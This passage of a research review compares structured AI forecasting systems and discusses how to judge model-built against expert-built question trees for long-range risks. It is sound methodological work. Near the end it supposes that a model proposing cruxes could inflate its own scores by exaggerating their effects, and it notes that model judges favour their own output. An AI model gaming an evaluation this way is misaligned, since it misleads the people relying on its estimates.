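In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) use a formula for the final calculation. Their system, AuditForecast, first looks for a standard quantitative model that suits the question. For a question about whether a share price will pass a threshold, it usually assumes that the logarithm of the price is normally distributed and calculates the chance of ending above the threshold. It then searches for news that this model leaves out and gives each item a likelihood ratio. After removing items that the starting model already covers and merging items with a common cause, it multiplies the starting odds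 by the remaining ratios.

The researchers compared this with an agent that searches the web and then gives a probability. Both used the same language models and were tested on up to 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. These are the Brier scores with GPT-5.4, alongside the market price when the agent made its forecast.

| Questions | Ordinary search agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
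|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, shares | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.127 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.158 |
| Polymarket, sports | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.254 |
| Kalshi (another prediction market), all | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| FutureX (a forecasting benchmark), all | 0.127 | 0.092 | – |

AuditForecast also did better overall with two smaller models, although with GPT-5.4 mini on FutureX the score barely changed (0.122 to 0.121). The main results have no confidence intervals. More searching does not explain the gain, because in a separate comparison on 90 questions, AuditForecast searched far less often than the ordinary agent at medium and high reasoning effort and was still more accurate.

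Much of the gain may come from starting with a good formula. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the news items improved this only to 0.094. On Polymarket's sports questions, the whole system made almost no difference. A tree about extinction has no established formula to start from, so it would depend mainly on the kind of estimate that contributed least here.

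Cao and colleagues tested the multiplication step separately on 37 events. The full system scored 0.0764 (lower is better), compared with 0.0815 when the agent weighed the same kind of evidence in prose rather than multiplying, and 0.0824 without the check for common causes. Both differences favour the structured method, but they are tiny for so few events. Forecasting 50% instead of 75% for a single event that then happened would account for the whole gap between prose and multiplication.

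### Calculation with the evidence held fixed

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a model that read all the same evidence at once. LEAP judges each piece of evidence separately and combines the judgements by Bayes' rule. They used five models and 347 tasks, but only 157 were forecasting questions. The rest were research puzzles with existing answers, which the researchers had mostly turned into multiple-choice questions. LEAP chose the right answer more often with every model, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Its Brier score was better with three models, by 0.012 to 0.106, and slightly worse with the other two.

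LEAP makes many more calls than the ordinary method, so Chen and colleagues also tested the ordinary method with LEAP's starting probability and a similar amount of computation. They used GPT-5.4 mini on 60 tasks.

| Method | Tokens per task | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything and forecast | 5,733 | 0.269 |
| The same, given LEAP's starting probability | 6,521 | 0.251 |
| Average of two such forecasts | 11,753 | 0.250 |
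| LEAP without repeated calls | 5,869 | 0.222 |
| Full LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 |

Extra computation barely improved the ordinary method's accuracy, and LEAP was more accurate even at the lower budget. This is the best evidence that the structure itself can help, although it comes from one small model and 60 tasks. Without the starting probability, LEAP scored 0.281, worse than reading everything at once.

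*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found the opposite when comparing a formula with a model's overall judgement. Murphy's agent keeps a running summary of its probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the open questions. After every search, it rewrites the summary and chooses a new probability without using a formula. To test a formula, Murphy replayed the same evidence on 80 questions and had a model rate how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Software turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and applied Bayes' rule.

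The agent's own judgement had a Brier score of 0.088. The best of the eight Bayesian versions scored 0.117, and the starting probability alone scored 0.136. (Murphy reports these as Brier Index values, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier).) The Bayesian formula did worse than the agent's judgement even though Murphy had chosen the weight on the evidence to suit these same 80 questions. When the model rated each search result without seeing the earlier ones, the best weight was only 5% of full weight. At full weight, the formula would count overlapping news many times.

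Gemini 3 Flash produced the ratings, so a more capable model might have narrowed the gap. The baselines also differed, since LEAP beat relatively small models that read all the evidence in one pass, whereas Murphy's formula was compared with an agent that had revised its view after each search. Plausibly, a formula improves accuracy when a model combines evidence badly but reduces it when the model already does this well.

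The written summary improved accuracy for two Gemini models but showed no clear gain for GPT-5.4. On about 400 questions, it raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% interval 1.95 to 4.25) and 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash (1.12 to 3.02). For GPT-5.4 the change was −0.4 points (−0.86 to just above zero). Separately, Murphy found that averaging more independent runs improved accuracy, so a system that makes extra calls to break a question down could get some of the same benefit without breaking it down.

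A formula can do better when it learns its weights from past outcomes. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests predictions of whether a set of training data will make a model misaligned. Its system reduces each case to four signals and combines them with a rule learned from examples. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases almost as well (0.785 against 0.801, where 0.5 is chance), but its probabilities were much less well calibrated. The learned rule kept improving until it had about 1,000 examples, and no such collection exists for the cruxes of a question about 2100.

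### From weeks to decades

All the forecasting experiments with models used questions that resolved within weeks or months. They can show whether a model uses its information better when it considers the parts of a question separately. LEAP's advantage grew with the forecasting period, from 6.8 points on FutureX's scoring scale at seven days to 11.9 points at 60 days. This is encouraging for longer questions, but the comparison divided at most 60 tasks among three periods, and two months is still very short for a conditional tree.

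The systems also differed in what they broke down. LEAP, AuditForecast and Murphy's formula combine existing evidence, while the agents in the subquestion experiment forecast future events but not their effect on the main question. None of these four experiments tested P(U|C) for a future crux, the number that distinguishes a conditional tree from a list of related forecasts. The conditional-odds prompt, which called for that number, made forecasts worse.

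Brier scores on ordinary questions are also a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy on small risks. If an event has a 0.25% chance, a forecaster who says 1% overstates the risk fourfold, but their Brier score is worse by only 0.00006 on average. An even chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level would require roughly 700 independent questions with the same probability. A tree allows some earlier tests because its nearer cruxes resolve first. Those outcomes can show whether a model's forecasts of the cruxes are accurate, but not whether it has correctly estimated how much each crux changes the risk of extinction.

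## Comparing model-built and human-built trees

When an ultimate question won't resolve for decades, researchers can't use accuracy to judge whether a model or a group of experts has built the better tree. They would have to compare the trees themselves, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison of complete trees for the same ultimate question. The direct evidence comes from two small tests of single questions. Researchers in other fields have compared whole diagrams drawn by models and by people, and their results suggest several ways a comparison of trees could go wrong.

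### What makes a tree good

| Property | One way to measure it | How a poor tree could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Resolvable questions | Share of questions that independent readers resolve the same way | The questions are clear but trivial |
| Informative nodes | Percent of maximum VOI | The nodes restate the ultimate question |
| Coverage of the main pathways | Share of the risk in cases where at least one node happens | The nodes are so broad that one nearly always happens |
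| Little redundancy | Correlation between the nodes' answers | The nodes have nothing to do with each other or with the ultimate question |
| Coherent numbers | Gaps between separate estimates and the rules of probability | The builder gave 50% for everything |
| Use to someone deciding | Decision value | The tree suits one decision and no other |

A tree can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. When Dai and colleagues tested eight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo came last on informativeness, even though 94% of its cruxes were resolvable, compared with 91.5% of GPT-5.4's.

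Coverage is the hardest property to measure. The invented airline has a 13.1% chance of bankruptcy, and 4.2 percentage points of that come from cases where it keeps both its credit line and its rating. A tree with those two nodes therefore covers 68% of the risk. Adding "sales will fall in at least one month" would bring the figure close to 100% without identifying a cause. A researcher could instead ask independent experts to list the main pathways and count how many the tree includes, but the experts may miss some too. A tree about the future also has no complete source to check it against, and *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) notes that comparing a model's output with the source material by hand is the only way to find omissions.

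Some of the properties conflict. Precise criteria make a question easier to resolve but can leave out part of the original concern, as when the Forecasting Research Institute's writers dropped the feeble response from the "administrative disempowerment" question. More nodes improve coverage, but each one takes forecasters' time. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that complex, technical questions also attract fewer forecasters, and policymakers get little use from a question that nobody forecasts.

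Redundancy also depends on who is reading the tree. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Hickman and Agrawal imagine two people reading the same two questions about how governments handle crises. The first thinks in terms of general institutional competence, so for them the answer to one question largely predicts the answer to the other. The second thinks governments can be good at one kind of crisis and bad at another, and so needs both answers.

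### Two small tests

Hickman and Agrawal ran the only known blind comparison of cruxes written by a model and by people, in a session called the "Good Questions Tournament" at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half the participants wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what percentage of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged the cruxes by making forecasts, from which the organizers calculated VOI. Some of the cruxes came from a version of GPT-3.5 that the organizers had fine-tuned, or trained further, for this task. The judges didn't know which these were, and the model's cruxes were on average more informative than the people's by this measure.

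Hickman and Agrawal call the tournament very small and would like to see more rigorous experiments. Their account doesn't give the scores or the number of participants and cruxes, so the difference could be due to chance. It also doesn't say whether anyone selected the best of the model's cruxes. Their scoring formula counts contradictions between a judge's forecasts as information, so a confusing crux could have scored well just because the judges answered inconsistently. An ordinary version of GPT-3.5 later did no better than random timing in Dai and colleagues' test. The fine-tuning may have helped a lot, or the attendees may have written weak cruxes in the time they had.

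The other test was less favourable to the models. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, describes an exercise at Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. A colleague wrote a detailed prompt asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Adler looked for questions that were clear and that mattered to policymakers, and found a different fault in each model's work:

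- ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto anything the Security Council proposes, so the answers were predictable.
- Gemini asked for exact casualty figures and for locations to the nearest kilometre, which no source provides.
- Claude set a threshold of 50% for sanctions without defining how to measure them.
- Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting had ended.

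Adler concluded that the models still needed a great deal of improvement. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) cites Adler's work and lists similar faults from the company's "trial runs", but gives no further data.

These are real faults, and other researchers have found similar ones. But Adler doesn't report how many questions had them, and no human-written questions went through the same review. Adler, who leads the company's question team, also knew that models had written the questions and admits to caring whether a model replaces that work. The exercise also seems to have tested first drafts, whereas Bosse and colleagues discarded almost nine in ten candidate questions to get a mostly usable set.

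The two tests are compatible because the judges at Manifest measured informativeness, while Adler was mostly concerned with clarity and relevance. A model could propose informative events and still word the questions badly.

### Good questions, poor tree

Even a large, careful test of individual cruxes would not show whether models or humans build better trees. For example, a model's tree for the airline might contain the lost credit line and the downgrade, while an expert's contains the lost credit line and the pilots' strike.

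| Tree | Average POM VOI of the two cruxes | POM VOI of both answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line and downgrade | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| Credit line and strike | 4.8% | 9.8% |

A contest that scored each crux separately, as the Manifest session and CruxBench did, would favour the model. But the expert's tree is more informative about bankruptcy, because the strike isn't related to the credit line. Scoring cruxes separately also misses reversed arrows, missing pathways and contradictions between branches.

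### Whole diagrams in other fields

The closest comparison of whole structures comes from psychotherapy. *InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 46 first therapy sessions. Two clinicians independently drew a graph of the causes of each patient's problems, and Llama-3 8B, a small and now old model, generated another. The table compares the shapes of the graphs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

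| Graphs compared | First 23 sessions | Other 23 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The two clinicians' | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| The model's and clinician A's | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| The model's and clinician B's | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's graphs fall within the variation between clinicians' graphs. That fits the first group of sessions, but in the second group the clinicians' graphs resembled each other considerably more than they resembled the model's.

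Reviewers with training in psychology also rated the model's graphs without knowing their origin. Average scores were about 3.2 to 3.6 out of 5, which Gupta and colleagues describe as similar to the range for human graphs. But the reviewers agreed with each other hardly more than they would by chance (a kappa of −0.02 to 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings can't establish that the two kinds of graph were equally good.

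The model's graphs were more interconnected than the clinicians', which tended to be chains of causes. The model averaged 1.06 triangles (three events all linked to each other) per graph, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the clinicians. Extra arrows make the tables in a question tree larger. For example, if a downgrade already leads to bankruptcy through the credit line, adding a direct arrow from the downgrade to bankruptcy completes a triangle and doubles the size of the bankruptcy table, which is worthwhile only if the direct effect is real.

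Extra detail can impress reviewers without making a structure more accurate. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026), 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students developed theories about academic writing on inequality and predicted which variables would be associated with a paper discussing racial or gender inequality. Raters who didn't know the source judged the models' theories to be of higher quality. Those theories had more paths and more unobserved variables, but the added complexity was not associated with more accurate predictions.

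The models still predicted well. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the average model scored 0.62 on the main associations for gender inequality, compared with 0.58 for the average person. For racial inequality, the two were almost equal at about 0.41. But when Li and colleagues combined each group's predictions for racial inequality, the people scored 0.58 and the models 0.48. On the main associations, the people kept an advantage even when the groups were the same size, because their theories were more diverse and combining them helped more. A model's tree might therefore be better than a single expert's but worse than one that combined several experts' ideas.

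Two other comparisons offer weaker evidence. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that models found 70% to 90% of the key nodes in human experts' graphs of cyber attacks, but often missed stages such as the attacker's initial reconnaissance. In healthcare, *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) found that Bayesian networks built by models tended to have lower entropy than those built with expert input, and treats this as an advantage. But low entropy only means that a network's forecasts are confident. A network that gave the airline a 1% chance of bankruptcy would have lower entropy than one that gave it 13.1%, regardless of which forecast was more accurate.

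### How much one set of questions adds to another

A model's tree could also be valuable if it includes ideas that the experts missed. McCaslin and colleagues tried one way to measure this when comparing their interview questions with those on forecasting platforms. Tegan McCaslin rated each expert idea about alignment from 0 to 1, according to how much of it was missing from the most similar platform question. A separate rating compared the questions' final wording.

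| Uniqueness rating | Meaning for an expert's idea | Ideas | Finished questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A platform question captures all of it | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | A platform question captures most of it | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | A platform question captures part of it | 12 | 9 |
| 0.8 | Some overlap, but most of it is missing | 12 | 15 |
| 1 | Completely unique | 5 | 4 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.71 |

One expert's idea was an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It scored 0 because a platform already had a question about such an event. Another expert's idea, that the next generation of machine learning researchers might have a culture more favourable to alignment, scored 1. The two averages are similar, but the ratings for an idea and its finished question matched only about 40% of the time. Writing out the criteria often made a question more or less distinctive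 than the idea behind it.

McCaslin and colleagues present this as a demonstration. The only rater had conducted 11 of the 24 interviews and helped write the questions, so an independent rater might have found the ideas less original. The scale also measures novelty rather than value, so a question with little bearing on an airline's bankruptcy, such as "Will the airline repaint its planes?", would score 1 against any sensible tree on the subject.

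The ratings also depend on the direction of the comparison. If an expert's ten ideas all appear among a model's 40, the expert's set scores 0 against the model's, while most of the model's ideas may count as unique. Researchers should therefore rate the sets in both directions and give each source the same number of questions. Models differ greatly in how much they write. In tests by Reber and colleagues, one model extracted 160 cruxes per game and another extracted 59 from the same basketball forecasts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which tests automated safety analysis, found that a coverage measure rose with the volume of the model's output. Adjusting for volume removed most of the difference in coverage.

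### Choosing the judges

People may prefer cruxes that fit what they already believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts and superforecasters rated the same 13 questions, and only three were in both groups' top six, about as many as two unrelated rankings would share on average (2.8). A tree full of questions about alignment would probably win if the experts judged it and lose if the superforecasters did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that for numerical estimates, too, disagreement between groups of experts leaves even the human baseline uncertain.

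Replacing people with a model judge is cheaper but can look more reliable than it is. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts and a model compare pairs of AI-written research reports. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test used only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for the model's agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%. On executive decision tasks, *EuroExec* (2026) also found that a model judge correlated better with people than people did with each other, partly because the model exaggerated the difference between the best and worst answers. The model also failed to reproduce the variety of human opinion, which matters for trees because people disagree about which cruxes are informative.

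Model judges may also overrate text that sounds plausible. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 45 workers rated AI-written scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents in their jobs, and a model rated all 8,356 scenarios.

| Average rating out of 5 | Workers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Useful | 3.70 | 3.38 |

The workers saw only about 100 of the scenarios, so the averages may not be directly comparable.

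Models also tend to favour their own output, so a judge should at least come from a different model family. That won't necessarily solve the problem, because the two models may have learned from much the same text. *ThreatForest* (2026), which generates diagrams of cyber attacks, warns that a model judge can share the generator's blind spots. If both models omit a pilots' strike, the airline's tree could get full marks for coverage even though the strike is missing.

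The judging becomes circular if whoever proposes a crux also estimates its VOI. Suppose a model proposes the resignation of the airline's finance director, gives it a 30% chance, and puts the chance of bankruptcy at 25% if it happens and 8% if it doesn't. The resignation then scores 6.3%, the same as the lost credit line, even if it has no connection with bankruptcy. A model that exaggerates the effect of its cruxes would score higher than one that estimates the effect accurately. Experts rating their own ideas could also gain by exaggerating. Hickman and Agrawal suggest having people forecast on each other's trees, which would remove this advantage and show where they disagree.

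### A fair comparison

Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* argues that people and AI systems should forecast the same questions at the same time, under the same rules and with the same information. A fair comparison of trees could apply these conditions as follows:

1. Researchers choose a range of ultimate questions, most of which will resolve within two years and a few of which are distant.
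2. A group of experts, a model, and a group of experts using a model each build a tree for every ultimate question. Each tree has ten questions, and all the builders use information up to the same date.
3. One team of editors puts all the trees into the same format and removes stylistic clues to who built them.
4. Raters from opposed camps, none of whom built a tree, estimate the probabilities without knowing the source. The researchers report each camp's results separately.
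5. As the nodes resolve, the researchers score the forecasts and test whether the answers were useful.

The limit is on the number of questions, not time, because a model works in minutes and experts need hours. The researchers should report the cost of each tree separately and let the experts work together. Good Judgment complains that the superforecasters in ForecastBench had to answer many questions under severe time pressure and without teams, which may have understated what people can do.

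Shared editing could hide a difference in skill. DeepSeek's crux about the Louvre theft scored far lower than Claude Opus's because it also required a formal charge. An editor who simplified the crux would have removed that mistake. The editors should therefore leave events, thresholds and dates alone, and raters should score a sample of the unedited questions too.

The researchers would also need to check the raters. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had reviewers rate a blinded mixture of AI research proposals and human papers and guess which were AI-generated. If raters can usually tell which trees a model built, hiding the source has not ruled out prejudice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes testing whether a cybersecurity expert would notice some deliberately falsified estimates. The expert objected to three of them. A comparison of trees could similarly include an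 irrelevant question and two versions of the same question, to test whether raters score the first low and the other two similarly.

To judge whole trees, raters would have to forecast the ultimate question for combinations of answers. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 combinations, so each rater could see only a sample. Once the nodes have resolved, the researchers could give forecasters all the answers from one randomly chosen tree and measure how much their forecasts of the ultimate question improve. Another group should receive ten random facts from the same period, a control that Dai and colleagues' experiment with single cruxes lacked. The forecasters must not already know the answers or facts they are given, so models whose training data predates them would be the easiest to use. For questions that resolve far in the future, the researchers could only ask the raters again and check whether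 they had changed their minds as they predicted.

Such a study would have to be large. The cruxes in a tree share a builder and a subject, so each ultimate question provides only one independent comparison. If the model built the better tree for 60% of ultimate questions, the study would need about 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, or about 50 if the true figure were 70%. Interviewing five experts per question for an hour each would take 1,000 hours for 200 questions, compared with 24 hours of interviews in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.
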